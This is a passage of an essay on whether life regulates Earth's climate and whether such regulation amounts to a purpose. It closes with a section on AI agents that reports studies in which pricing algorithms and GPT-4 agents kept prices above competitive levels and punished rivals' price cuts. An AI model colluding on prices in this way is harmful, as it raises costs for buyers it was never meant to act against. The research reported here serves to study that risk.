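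Unlike weathering, this loop could act within weeks or years, and researchers could test each link. Patricia Quinn and Timothy Bates reviewed two decades of such tests in *Nature* in 2011 and found problems with every link. Many of the particles that seed clouds over the ocean come from sea spray or mix down from higher in the atmosphere, so changes in the plankton's output barely affect their number. Extra particles do not reliably brighten clouds. The plankton's output also seems to respond only weakly to changes in temperature and sunlight. Quinn and Bates concluded that biological control of cloud particles through dimethyl sulphide probably does not exist, and that it was time to retire the hypothesis.

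Later work has further weakened the case for this chain. In 2021 Gordon Novak and colleagues reported that clouds quickly absorb one of the main products of dimethyl sulphide, which leaves less material to form new particles. The direction of the feedback is also in doubt. Warm surface water mixes less with the nutrient-rich water below, so a warmer ocean might have fewer plankton, release less gas and warm further. Lovelock himself raised this possibility in a 2006 book.

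Plankton may still affect clouds, but the effect regulates the climate only if it changes with temperature, in the right direction and by enough to matter, and the evidence for that is poor.

### Ice ages

Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that over the past 800,000 years carbon dioxide was about 180 parts per million in the coldest periods and about 280 in the mild ones. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit set the pace of the ice ages. These changes shift sunlight between seasons and latitudes but hardly alter the yearly total, so something must have amplified their effect. Ice sheets reflected sunlight, and carbon dioxide fell as the planet cooled, which cooled it further.

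If each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the Earth by 3 degrees, the drop from 280 to 180 parts per million cools it by

3 × ln(280/180) / ln 2 ≈ 1.9 degrees.

That is roughly a third of the total cooling in the last ice age. On this timescale, the carbon cycle made the climate less stable. Living things probably played a part, because plankton carry carbon to the deep sea when they die and sink, and more carbon seems to have stayed there in cold periods. Changes in ocean circulation and chemistry also contributed, and researchers still disagree about how much each factor mattered.

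The weathering thermostat is too slow to have prevented this. In models, it takes 200,000 to 400,000 years to remove about two thirds of a disturbance, as Arnscheidt and Rothman report, while the last ice age took about 100,000 years to come and go. The thermostat is also too slow to remove the carbon dioxide that people are adding to the air on any timescale that matters to them.

### Frozen oceans and the rise of oxygen

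A larger failure came when ice reached the tropics. Kasting (2019), who helped propose the thermostat, concludes that it has kept water liquid at the Earth's surface except perhaps during "Snowball Earth" episodes near the beginning and end of the Proterozoic (2.5 billion to 539 million years ago). Once ice covers enough of the planet, it reflects so much sunlight that the surface cools faster than carbon dioxide from volcanoes can warm it.

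The thermostat also explains how such a planet thaws. On a frozen Earth there is almost no rain or running water, so weathering nearly stops and volcanic carbon dioxide accumulates. Walker and colleagues calculated that, at today's rate of release, it would reach 1 bar (about the pressure of the whole present atmosphere) in 20 million years, enough to melt the ice. The recovery does not depend on organisms, most of which would be dead or confined to small refuges.

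Whether these episodes count against homeostasis depends on which conditions were supposed to stay steady. Dyke and Weaver define the Earth's stability as the persistence of the conditions that a widespread biosphere needs, and they count the planet as stable despite these episodes. But in 1974 Lovelock and Margulis inferred that the oceans had never frozen, and this was part of their reason for thinking that life was in control.

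Life may also have helped to cause the freezing. In the 2025 journal issue *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, James Kasting and Aoshuang Ji write that before about 2.4 billion years ago, the air held less than one part per million of oxygen near the ground and 100 to 10,000 times as much methane. Methane-making microbes had helped to warm the planet. When oxygen from photosynthesis built up, methane fell for a time, and the lost warming could have contributed to the glaciations that reached low latitudes. Kasting and Ji suggest that a second rise in oxygen, near the end of the Proterozoic, may have had the same effect.

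Oxygen may thus have helped freeze the planet as well as poisoning many of its microbes, and, as Doolittle's argument implies, nothing in natural selection prevented this.

Yet the oxygen record also contains long periods of regulation. Kasting and Ji think that oxygen stayed at about 2 per cent of the air, a tenth of its present share, for most of the Proterozoic, because any rise made it react faster with newly exposed rock, which removed it from the air. The earlier, oxygen-poor state resisted change too. In Horne and colleagues' model of the ancient ocean and air, oxygen took longer to build up in the air when photosynthesis began releasing it earlier. The photosynthesisers reduced their own supply of the nutrient phosphorus, which became locked away in sediments that could not release it until the air contained oxygen.

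Air with little or no oxygen suited microbes that oxygen kills, but it would have been disastrous for animals, which did not yet exist. Long stable periods with abrupt changes between them resemble the plateaus in Dyke and Weaver's simulations. They are evidence that the Earth has regulated its air at several successive levels, and organisms that did well at one level often did badly at the next.

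### Tyrrell's three hypotheses

In his 2013 book *On Gaia*, Tyrrell tested the Gaia hypothesis against two rivals. Under the geological hypothesis, life only adapts to whatever conditions rocks, volcanoes and the sun create. Under the coevolution hypothesis, life and its environment affect each other, but with no general tendency towards conditions that suit life. Tyrrell compared the predictions of all three with the evidence.

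| Question | Geological | Coevolutionary | Gaia | Tyrrell's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has life greatly changed the environment? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are conditions especially favourable to life? | Only as far as life has adapted to them | Only as far as life has adapted to them | Yes | No |
| Has life kept conditions stable? | No | Not in general | Yes | Not in general |

The oxygen in the air is enough to rule out the geological hypothesis. Tyrrell argued against Gaia on the grounds that the Earth has often been colder than would suit life best, most obviously in the ice ages. He also pointed to a shortage of usable nitrogen, which slows the growth of much of the life on land and in the sea even though nitrogen gas makes up most of the air. He concluded that coevolution fits the evidence best.

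This is strong evidence against the optimizing version of Gaia, but Lovelock had already retreated from that version by 1989. It is weaker evidence against the homeostatic version. The microbes in the ExoGaia simulations could hold their planets steady only below the temperature that suited them best, so we would expect this kind of regulation to leave Earth somewhat colder than is best for its life.

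The third row is harder to judge, because the climate might have varied much more without life. Settling this requires either evidence of regulation in the record itself or a good estimate of how the climate of a lifeless Earth would have varied.

### Where the record shows a regulator

Arnscheidt and Rothman looked for such a sign in temperature records from the past 66 million years. The records come from chemical traces in the shells of tiny sea-floor organisms and in Antarctic ice, and together they cover timescales from hundreds of years to tens of millions.

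Their method relies on how temperature fluctuations grow over time. If nothing pulls the temperature back, its random changes add up, and the typical change over a period grows with the square root of the period's length, so a period a hundred times as long has ten times the typical change. If a feedback pulls the temperature back, changes stop adding up over periods longer than the feedback takes to act. Several feedbacks acting at different speeds can together keep the typical change roughly the same over a wide range of timescales.

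To measure this, Arnscheidt and Rothman took stretches of every length from the record, divided each in half, and calculated the difference between the average temperatures of the two halves. For stretches shorter than about 4,000 years, the difference grew roughly as the square root of the length. Between 4,000 and 400,000 years it stopped growing, whereas in an unregulated climate it would have grown about tenfold. Beyond 400,000 years it grew again, much as it would with no regulator.

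Earlier evidence for the thermostat was less direct. Researchers had found that the carbon entering and leaving the air and oceans usually balances to within a few per cent, and that weathering could explain how the ocean's chemistry recovered after a sudden warming 56 million years ago. Arnscheidt and Rothman's result covers ordinary fluctuations as well as rare disasters. The regulator cannot be identified from it, but the timescales narrow the list of candidates.

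| Process | Approximate timescale | Effect on temperature changes | Does it involve life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing of heat into the deep ocean | A few thousand years | Reduces them | No |
| Spread or retreat of vegetation | Around 10,000 years | Probably enlarges them | Yes |
| Growth or melting of ice sheets | Around 10,000 years | Probably enlarges them | No |
| Dissolving and burial of shells | Around 10,000 years | Reduces them | Yes |
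| Weathering of silicate rock | 100,000 years or more | Reduces them | Life speeds it up |

The last few million years are an exception. In those records, the fluctuations peak at timescales of around 30,000 years and shrink at longer ones, which Arnscheidt and Rothman attribute to the regular swing in and out of ice ages rather than to a stronger regulator.

Temperature fluctuations grow again on timescales longer than 400,000 years, even though weathering still responds to temperature. Arnscheidt and Rothman attribute this to a slow drift in the balance point to which weathering returns the climate. The balance point shifts as mountains rise and expose fresh rock, continents move, and new kinds of plant change how fast soil weathers, and no feedback restores it. Their simple model, which combined feedbacks acting over 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years with a slow unregulated drift, reproduced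 the same three ranges.

So on the timescales that matter most for Gaia, over which the sun brightens and new forms of life evolve, they found no sign of a regulator. For example, if the typical temperature change over 400,000 years were half a degree, and changes kept growing with the square root of time, the typical change over four billion years would be 50 degrees, enough to threaten most life. Arnscheidt told MIT News (2022) that there had been "some stabilization, but pure luck likely also played a role".

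The records cover less than a fiftieth of the Earth's history, so a limit that acts only near the extremes could easily have been missed. The climate may also drift within some ranges and jump between them. *Transitions between persistent climate–carbon regimes coincide with elevated Phanerozoic biosphere vulnerability* applies this idea to the past 539 million years.

### An Earth without life

Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues simulated a lifeless Earth. Their model covers the planet from core to atmosphere, starting 50 million years after it formed. The core and mantle cool, the plates move, volcanoes release carbon dioxide and water, and weathering removes carbon dioxide faster when the planet is warmer. The air consists of nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water vapour, without the oxygen and methane that life supplies.

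In the simulation the sun brightens from about 70 per cent of its present strength, and carbon dioxide falls from around 1 bar to 0.0003 bar. After the first 100 million years or so, the average temperature stays between about 12 and 24 °C. After 4.5 billion years the model Earth closely resembles the real Earth before industry. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues compared 19 of its properties with measurements. They report a match on all 19 in their abstract, but in their results only 17 are within the measurement errors, while the acidity of the sea and its dissolved carbon dioxide are slightly outside. They conclude that life may not be required to keep a planet habitable.

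The match is less impressive than the count suggests. Eleven of the 19 properties describe the interior, such as the size of the solid core and the strength of the magnetic field, which say little about whether life regulates the climate. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues also adjusted the model to fit much of the rest:

- They set the strength of its clouds so that the final temperature came out right. This required clouds over 8 per cent of the planet, whereas the real figure is about 67.
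- They set how efficiently volcanoes release gas so that the final carbon dioxide and the size of the ocean came out right.
- They set the sea's calcium chemistry so that its total dissolved carbon came out right.

The two properties that missed their targets were among the few surface properties that nobody had tuned directly. A good match to today's surface is therefore mostly a sign that the model *can* be made to resemble the Earth. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe it as one of several possible histories.

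The weathering rate is the most serious difficulty. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues started from rates measured on today's continents, which include the effects of roots and soil microbes, so weathering on their lifeless planet may be too fast, perhaps severalfold. Slower weathering would make the planet warmer, by 3 degrees if life doubles the rate and 15 if life multiplies it by ten, according to the equations of Walker and colleagues. The planet would then no longer match the pre-industrial Earth, though it could still have liquid water. Carbonate minerals also form 100 to 100,000 times more slowly without organisms. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues argue that this slower formation may not matter much over billions of years, but they list it as an open question.

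Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues did not tune their model to match the early Earth or the long middle of its history, yet the model's temperature stayed mild while the sun brightened by almost half. This supports the view that weathering without life can prevent a planet from freezing or boiling. But that support depends on the accuracy of the model's weathering law, and a model with one average temperature for the whole planet cannot properly represent the spread of ice that leads to a Snowball Earth. The simulation also has no eruptions or asteroids to disturb the climate, and one run cannot show how often a lifeless planet would freeze or boil.

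Their lifeless Earth is colder than much of the geological evidence suggests the real one was. They note that methane from microbes may have warmed the young planet by 5 to 10 degrees. Later, life cooled it by speeding up weathering. A supporter of Gaia would hope to find this pattern, with life warming the planet when the sun was faint and cooling it when the sun was brighter, but it could also be a coincidence between two by-products of life. The microbial methane also left the planet exposed to sudden cooling when oxygen rose.

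Even a perfect model of a lifeless Earth would leave part of the dispute open, because a planet that can stay habitable without life might still be steadier with it. Kirchner's strong form of homeostatic Gaia is a claim about that difference. Testing it would require simulating the Earth many times with life and many times without, under the same range of shocks, weathering rates and clouds. Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues propose varying the weathering and clouds in future work, but so far they have simulated the Earth only without life.

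## Whether a system that regulates itself is aiming at anything

Even if life does make the Earth's climate steadier, which nobody has yet established, it would not follow that the planet aims at a steady climate. Critics suspected from the start that Lovelock and Margulis had assumed a purpose without saying so, and the wording of the 1974 paper gave them grounds. Dawkins held that the language of purpose is empty unless natural selection lies behind it.

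Lovelock defended the hypothesis by pointing to the thermostat, which regulates temperature without foresight, and he thought a planet needed none either. He also turned the complaint back on Dawkins, the author of *The Selfish Gene*. Meynell and Lopez quote his remark that the planet is "alive in the same way that a gene is selfish".

This is a fair complaint about metaphors, but Dawkins can say what "selfish" stands for: genes whose effects get them copied become common. Lovelock needs an equally plain translation of "regulates for the biosphere". The thermostat doesn't supply one, because somebody who wanted a warm room built it and turned the dial. Whether Daisyworld, which has no dial, aims at anything depends on what counts as aiming.

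### Purpose as negative feedback

The most generous account came from the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow (1943), who proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* to define purpose by what an object does, ignoring how it works inside. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about systems that act to close the gap between the present state and an intended one.

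In the scheme Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed, behaviour is purposeful if someone can interpret it as directed at a final condition. It is teleological if the remaining distance from that condition controls it, so "teleological" means "controlled by negative feedback". A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, although its maker had a purpose, because its hands are not moving towards any final position. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for feedback, so its strike is purposeful but not teleological. The scheme does not require a cause to come after its effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this requirement was the main reason scientists had discarded teleology.

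Daisyworld is not much like a homing torpedo, whose error shrinks to zero when it hits the target. On Daisyworld, the difference between each colour's growth and its deaths shrinks to zero, but the planet's average temperature settles at a different level for each brightness of the star, so no single temperature is the final condition. An observer could call 22.5 °C the goal, since the daisies grow best there, but the planet misses it in a predictable direction whenever the star changes.

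For behaviour to count as purposeful, Rosenblueth and colleagues also required the object to supply the energy for its own output. They classed a soaring bird as passive because it only steers energy that stays outside it. Daisies change the planet's temperature by absorbing or reflecting sunlight, which makes them more like the soaring bird than the torpedo.

Without the energy requirement, Daisyworld counts as having a purpose, but so does almost everything else. A lifeless planet warmed by an asteroid impact radiates more heat and cools again. A bath with the tap running and the plug out returns to its old level after someone removes a bucketful. Gaia may well have a purpose in this weak sense, but no critic ever denied that.

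### Function as a selected effect

Dawkins judges a trait's function by its history, so by his standard the function of a white daisy's petals is to cool the daisy, and cooling the planet is a by-product.

In the version of Daisyworld with clouds, selection favours black petals for the same reason as in the original, but the petals have the opposite effect on the planet. Their effect on the planet therefore cannot be their function.

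By this standard, two planets could behave identically but differ in their functions. If a gardener sowed a new planet with randomly chosen seeds of black and white daisies, it would hold its temperature as well as Daisyworld does, but on the first day none of its petals would have a history of selection there. Experiments on a planet's present behaviour therefore cannot settle whether its regulation is a function in Dawkins's sense. As Hermida and Okasha argued, a by-product can acquire a function at a higher level, but only if there is a population of things at that level.

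Meynell and Lopez prefer another notion, causal-role function, which does not depend on a part's history. A part's causal role is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. We can work out that the heart's role is to pump blood without knowing how hearts evolved, and we can likewise say that the nitrogen cycle has a function in maintaining the Earth. In this sense, white daisies have the function of cooling their planet.

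A part's causal role depends on which capacity of the system somebody chooses to explain. When white daisies die off under a very bright star, their death contributes just as surely to the planet's capacity to overheat. On the real Earth, oxygen made animals possible and may also have helped to freeze the oceans. Causal roles are a sensible way to describe what the parts of a planet do, but they give no reason to single out regulation as what the parts are for.

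### Must a regulator contain a model?

A stricter account attributes aims only to agents, meaning systems that represent the state they are after and find a new route to it when the old one fails. If a door closes between a cat and a mouse, the cat may go round by the window, whereas a ball rolling towards the mouse would stop at the door.

Daisyworld seems to fail the standard because no daisy represents the planet's temperature. But a well-known theorem appears to show that any successful regulator must represent what it regulates. If so, Daisyworld would meet half of the standard just by regulating its temperature.

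The theorem comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. This is the same Ashby who built the homeostat. They considered a system with various possible states and a regulator with various possible actions, where the state and the action together determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful if the outcomes had the lowest possible entropy, which here measures how widely the outcomes scatter.

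Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Making the more common outcome even more likely would reduce the entropy of the outcomes. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, while a 75 to 25 split has 0.81 bits. So a regulator that mixes its actions in this way is not the best possible. In the best regulators, all the actions taken in a given state lead to the same outcome, so all but one can be dropped. That leaves exactly one action for each state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model, and their proof establishes no more than that.

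Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* proves much less than its title promises. It has been cited over 1,700 times, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, but people still argue about whether it shows what it claims to. Conant and Ashby conceded that a needlessly complicated regulator can be equally successful without being a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth pointed out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system, and that a regulator which merely copied the system's state would count as a model of it. So would a regulator that did the same thing in every state, if that worked best. The theorem also scores a regulator by how little the outcome varies, not by whether the outcome is good, so a heater that held a room at exactly 60 °C would get a perfect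 score.

By this standard, the daisies do model their sun. As long as both colours survive, each level of the sun's brightness corresponds to one mixture of black and white daisies, so an astronomer could work out the brightness from the planet's colours. But no part of Daisyworld uses the mixture as information about the sun, so the daisies model it only in the limited sense that the height of the mercury in a thermometer models the weather.

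Conant and Ashby also distinguished regulators that respond to an error from those that respond to its cause. If cold air blows past a cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold and its body makes more heat before its blood cools. The part of its brain that reacts to a fall in blood temperature is only a backup. Conant and Ashby called responding to the error primitive, and built their argument around the other kind. Daisyworld is the primitive kind, because its mixture of colours begins to change only after the planet has warmed.

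Wentworth worked out when a regulator must contain a model. A sailor, for example, might hear a detailed weather report in the morning and learn only at noon whether she is to fish, race or carry passengers. If she has to choose well in every case while remembering as little as possible, she must remember her best estimate of the weather, with a probability for each possibility. She needs this model because the information arrives before she knows what she will use it for. A daisy always has the same task, growing where it stands, so it doesn't need a model for this reason.

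### Beliefs that belong to the observer

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple creatures that perform their tasks with no apparent internal model. These creatures seem to contradict the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) deal with such cases by redefining what it means to have a model.

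In their version, an observer divides the world into an agent and its environment and decides which combinations of the two are good. For a thermostat, these might be all the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good combinations, R, that the system never leaves once it is inside. When the agent is in state x, the observer can credit it with believing that the environment is in one of the states

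ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. A person who starts with the belief ψ(x) and knows what the agent has just done and sensed can work out which states the environment could now be in. The belief that goes with the agent's next state includes all of those states. It may also include others, as if the agent had forgotten something.

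The theorem covers every good regulator because it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can only credit it with a belief that never changes. At the other extreme, a detective's beliefs narrow as clues come in, and most creatures fall between the two.

The theorem also applies to Daisyworld. Suppose the white daisies are the agent, a star of constant brightness is the environment, and a combination of the two is good if white daisies cover at least 1 per cent of the planet. Daisies that cover only 1 per cent will last only if the star's brightness is no more than about 1.22, while daisies that cover 65 per cent can last up to about 1.56. An observer may therefore credit a sparse population with the belief that the star is below 1.22 and a dense one with the belief that it is below 1.56. The belief becomes vaguer as the daisies spread, which the theorem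 permits. It is the observer's description of which stars the population could survive, and no individual daisy has such a belief.

Virgo and colleagues write that the beliefs and goals belong to the observer as much as to the system, and that a different observer could attribute different ones. For a robot, the designer's intentions can determine which states are good, and for an organism, a biologist can appeal to its evolutionary history. A planet has no designer, and Doolittle and his critics dispute whether it has the right kind of history. The theorem therefore can't be used to show that Gaia has a goal, because someone has to supply the goal before the theorem applies.

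### Experiments on Daisyworld

The definitions leave room for argument, but experiments on the model planet can show what its regulation consists of.

The first test is to brighten the sun, say to a luminosity of 1.2, which Daisyworld withstands. This distinguishes a regulated planet from one that is merely steady, like the air in a cave. It does not show that the planet is aiming at anything, because the weathering of rock also counteracts a brightening sun, though less effectively.

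If every white daisy is removed while the star stays at 1.2, the planet warms from 20.1 °C to nearly 45 °C, because the remaining black daisies darken a tenth of the surface and no other process takes over the cooling. The heat kills the black daisies, and the planet settles at 40.9 °C, the temperature it would have had if nothing had ever grown there.

The result depends on removing all the white daisies. If they still cover 1 per cent of the planet, they grow slightly faster than they die and eventually cool it to about 20 °C again. The planet recovers as it did before, but only because the star is not too bright. At a luminosity of 1.3, the bare planet would be at 47 °C, and the few surviving daisies would die.

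Evolution makes the case harder because it can look like a search for new ways to cool the planet. In Lenton and Lovelock's version, the daisies' colour mutates, so if someone removed the white daisies, another pale one could appear and cool the planet. But selection favours traits that help a daisy grow better than its neighbours, and only some of these happen to cool the planet. Suppose two mutations arise on the overheated planet. One makes a daisy pale, and the other makes it release a gas that cools the whole planet equally, and far more effectively. Selection favours only the pale petals, because the gas gives its daisy no advantage over its neighbours. A system pursuing a cooler planet would favour either mutation.

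In the removal test, the new route should therefore serve the supposed goal without separately benefiting whatever part of the system has to take it.

A third experiment is to look for the planet's temperature setting. In a room thermostat, the setting is the gap between the metal strip and the contact, and anyone can change it without touching the heater or the house. The body's setting can also move by itself, as in a fever, when it rises and the patient shivers at a temperature that would normally be comfortable. Daisyworld has no separate setting to adjust. Changing the daisies' death rate does not change the planet's temperature, as long as both colours survive. To keep the planet warmer, you would have to change the daisies' growth curve so that they grew best at a higher temperature. The planet's temperature results from the temperature at which its daisies grow best, the colours of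 their petals and the way heat spreads between patches.

| System | Opposes a disturbance | Has a setting that can change by itself | Takes a new route when the usual one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air in a deep cave | No | No | No |
| Daisyworld | Yes | No | Only if the route benefits the daisies that take it |
| Room thermostat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person who wants a cool room | Yes | Yes | Yes |

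A system can have a set point without pursuing it. A thermostat does nothing about a broken heater, whereas a person whose fan breaks will open a window, draw the blinds or go and sit in the cellar. Only the removal test, which takes away a system's usual means to see whether it tries another, distinguishes this kind of pursuit from regulation, and Daisyworld fails it.

### Earth as an organism

The removal test is arguably too strict for many living things. Meynell and Lopez require only that an organism's parts work together to maintain the whole, and they think that being an organism comes in degrees. They mention a stricter view, on which an organism also needs mechanisms that control its other mechanisms. The Earth may not have these, but Meynell and Lopez point out that plants and fungi are also rather loosely integrated.

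They also suggest treating the Earth's history as development, with the planet maturing much as an individual does. In their view this makes better sense of the seeming direction in that history than evolutionary theory, which has no place for progress. The comparison is weak at an important point, because an acorn grows into an oak by a course that earlier oaks followed and selection refined, while the Earth had no predecessors to inherit a course from. The rise of oxygen also looks less like a stage of growth from the point of view of the microbes it poisoned.

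The Earth may still be an organism by Meynell and Lopez's definition. But such an organism need not represent a goal or seek new routes to it, so calling the planet one does not settle whether it aims at anything. Meynell and Lopez leave open whether their proposal is more than a matter of words. To show how it might be useful, they cite attempts to reduce methane from cattle by altering the animals' gut microbes. Someone who thought of the planet as a single body would also ask about the forests that cattle farming destroys.

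### The free energy reading

Montgomery and Hipólito (2023), in *Resurrecting Gaia*, apply the free energy principle, which is associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Most things drift towards disorder, but a living thing stays within the narrow range of states in which it can exist. The principle describes such a system as having an inside that interacts with the outside only through a boundary. The boundary's sensory states carry influence inwards, and its active states carry influence outwards. Friston argues that a system that maintains itself in this way will *appear* to infer what is outside it and to act to avoid surprises.

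The word "appear" matters because Montgomery and Hipólito do not claim that the planet wants anything. They accept that competition between daisies explains Daisyworld without any higher principle, and they describe the Earth's regulation as flexible, with no fixed set points. They regard Gaia as a perspective to be judged by its usefulness, one that "can at worst be called unpragmatic, but not false".

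This concedes a lot, because whether life has made the Earth's climate steadier is a question with a true answer, and we can't use a perspective that cannot be false to find it. Montgomery and Hipólito also argue that critics can't consistently call the hypothesis both false and unfalsifiable. But critics can call one version false and another unfalsifiable, as Kirchner did when he separated the versions.

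The free energy reading is limited as a guide to purpose in the same way as the theorem of Virgo and colleagues. Under both, something that persists can be described *as if* it had beliefs, and the description fits a doorstop as well as a person. Virgo and colleagues say that their work came partly from trying to remove the approximations and technical assumptions from one version of the free energy principle, but they don't know exactly how their theorem and the principle are related.

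### A planet whose members know

In *Gaia 2.0*, published in *Science* in 2018, Lenton and the French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour agree that Gaia has worked for 3.5 billion years without foresight or planning by any organism. They argue that humans are changing this by becoming aware of the global consequences of what they do. In their view, deliberate regulation, from personal choices to engineering the climate, is either already happening or about to become possible. In announcing the article, the University of Exeter (2018) reported a call to build an economy that recycles its materials and runs on sustainable energy, as the biosphere does.

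Latour and Lenton, in *Extending the Domain of Freedom*, find it paradoxical that everyone in climate politics accepts that the Earth is a regulated system people have pushed out of its normal conditions, while the claim that it regulates itself is still controversial. This is less paradoxical than they suggest, because someone can accept that rock weathering regulates the climate, and fear disturbing it, without believing that life does the regulating.

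Still, a planet with people on it differs from Daisyworld in ways the experiments would detect. In Paris in 2015, governments set the aim of holding global warming well below 2 °C. Negotiators could change that target without changing anything about how people grow. If one way of cutting emissions falls short, a government can try another, even one that has no other benefit for its own citizens.

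People and governments have a temperature target, but it doesn't follow that the population as a whole pursues it. A country that cuts its emissions bears the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone, like the microbe that makes the climate-steadying gas. Every member of the population can know the target and want it met while the temperature keeps rising. Finding out whether the population pursues the target would require the removal test, which means taking away the largest contributor and seeing whether the others make up the difference.

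## Whether populations of AI systems could regulate outcomes that none of them aims at

Many firms let software set their prices, and some now give whole tasks to agents, programs that act on instructions as well as answer questions. Many newer agents run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a given text. Agents share markets and computing services, as microbes share an atmosphere. A population of them might therefore hold some common condition steady, even though nobody gave any agent that task.

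The models of Gaia suggest several conditions that AI agents would have to meet to regulate an outcome none of them aims at. The agents need a shared variable, such as a market price or the length of a queue. The variable has to change how active they are, or which of them people use, copy or retrain, because otherwise there is no feedback. Agents that do well when the variable is high have to push it down. They must also stop doing well at some values, since simulated daisies that could adapt to any temperature no longer regulated it.

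A population that meets these conditions will keep the variable at a level where its members can function. That level may not suit people outside the population who are also affected by the variable.

### A queue, as an illustration

Suppose that many agents send requests to one computing service, and that its queue is 10 requests longer than usual. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each minute, the agents that sent four in ten of the excess requests react. Some cancel the request and go elsewhere, while others send it again, hoping that a second copy will get through sooner.

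If a quarter of the reactions are resends, the first minute's four reactions remove three requests and add one. The excess falls from 10 to 8, then to 6.4, and after ten minutes it is about 1. If five in eight of the reactions are resends, four reactions remove 1.5 requests and add 2.5. The excess grows from 10 to 11, then to 12.1, and after ten minutes it is about 26. The queue recovers as long as fewer than half of the reactions are resends. In both cases, each agent responds only to its own wait, and none compares the queue with a target.

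Owners decide how many of their agents resend requests. If the service picks the next request at random, an agent with two copies waiting has twice the chance of getting through. An owner who compared agents during a busy spell would choose the kind that resends. As other owners did the same, a queue that used to recover would keep growing. Kirchner's argument about shared effects applies here, with agents in place of microbes, because resending gives an agent an advantage over its neighbours while the longer queue delays everyone.

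Agents might instead adapt to the queue by submitting requests hours before they need the results. Suppose that only four in a hundred excess requests then lead to a reaction, and that a quarter of the reactions are still resends. The excess falls from 10 to 9.8 in the first minute and is still above 8 after ten minutes. The delay doesn't harm the agents, but a person who needs an answer immediately has to wait behind them.

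### Pricing algorithms after a forced price cut

Economists have run this kind of test on very small populations of programs. In 2020 Calvano et al. reported experiments in which two pricing algorithms competed in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries one at random, and updates the table according to the result. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices and take account of what both had charged in the previous period.

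Each unit cost 1 to make. Two sellers each maximizing their own profit in a single period would charge about 1.47, which economists treat as the competitive price. A monopolist owning both firms would charge about 1.92. The algorithms mostly settled on prices in between, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

Calvano et al. then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other algorithm cut its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Both then raised their prices step by step, and in most cases they were back at the old level within five to seven periods. Because of this brief price war, more than 95 per cent of the forced cuts across 1,000 sessions lost money for the algorithm that made them, and the average loss was 3 or 4 per cent of long-run profits.

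This is regulation by the definition used since the 1974 paper, because the two algorithms' own response opposes the departure. Neither algorithm's table contains a target for the market price.

Calvano et al. argue that the algorithms were punishing the price cut, not just returning mechanically to equilibrium. After a small forced cut, both algorithms cut their prices further before raising them again, which would be odd in a mechanical return. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because some mechanical systems also move further from equilibrium before they return. Removing the means of punishment is a better test. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which could not respond to a cut, learned to charge close to the competitive price. Algorithms that gave little weight to the future did roughly the same, and their profits were only 16 per cent of the way from the competitive level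 to the monopoly level, compared with over 80 per cent for patient algorithms.

Critics doubted that this would happen in real markets. Q-learning needed about a million periods to reach these prices, which is 114 years at one price change an hour. A high price may also mean only that an algorithm has failed to learn, in which case a rival could profitably undercut it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested faster learners, which use neural networks and so learn about nearby prices as well as the one they have just charged. They needed about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly changes. Their profits ended, on average, about 30 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. But when an algorithm was forced to cut its price, the cut lost money only 36 per cent of the time. The other cuts were profitable, though typically by no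 more than a few hundredths of a per cent.

In one run that Frick examined closely, the pair of algorithms had two resting points, one at a high price and one near the competitive price. Prices climbed back to the high one after a small cut, but after a larger cut they fell to the low one and stayed there. Similarly, Daisyworld under a bright star recovers from a small cull of its daisies but not from a large one.

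Language models are already trained, so they do not need years of practice in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents in charge of two competing firms and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, and a small change in the wording of the instructions raised them further. The researchers also rewound a run and replaced the notes an agent had kept for itself with notes about avoiding a price war, and the agent then charged more. They report that the high prices also appear with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

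Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the result depends heavily on how people set up the agents. They studied sellers of identical goods in a market where every buyer chooses the cheaper seller. Most of the ordinary learning algorithms they tested ended up charging close to cost. Two language-model agents kept prices high if they saw the full record of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. When agents saw only summaries of their own past profits and chose a spread of prices every 25 periods, their prices drifted down towards cost.

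In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers themselves. Most of their agents, labelled "patient" in the table, had instructions to care about long-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data about its rival's past prices | 7% |
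| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm that is still learning | 8% |
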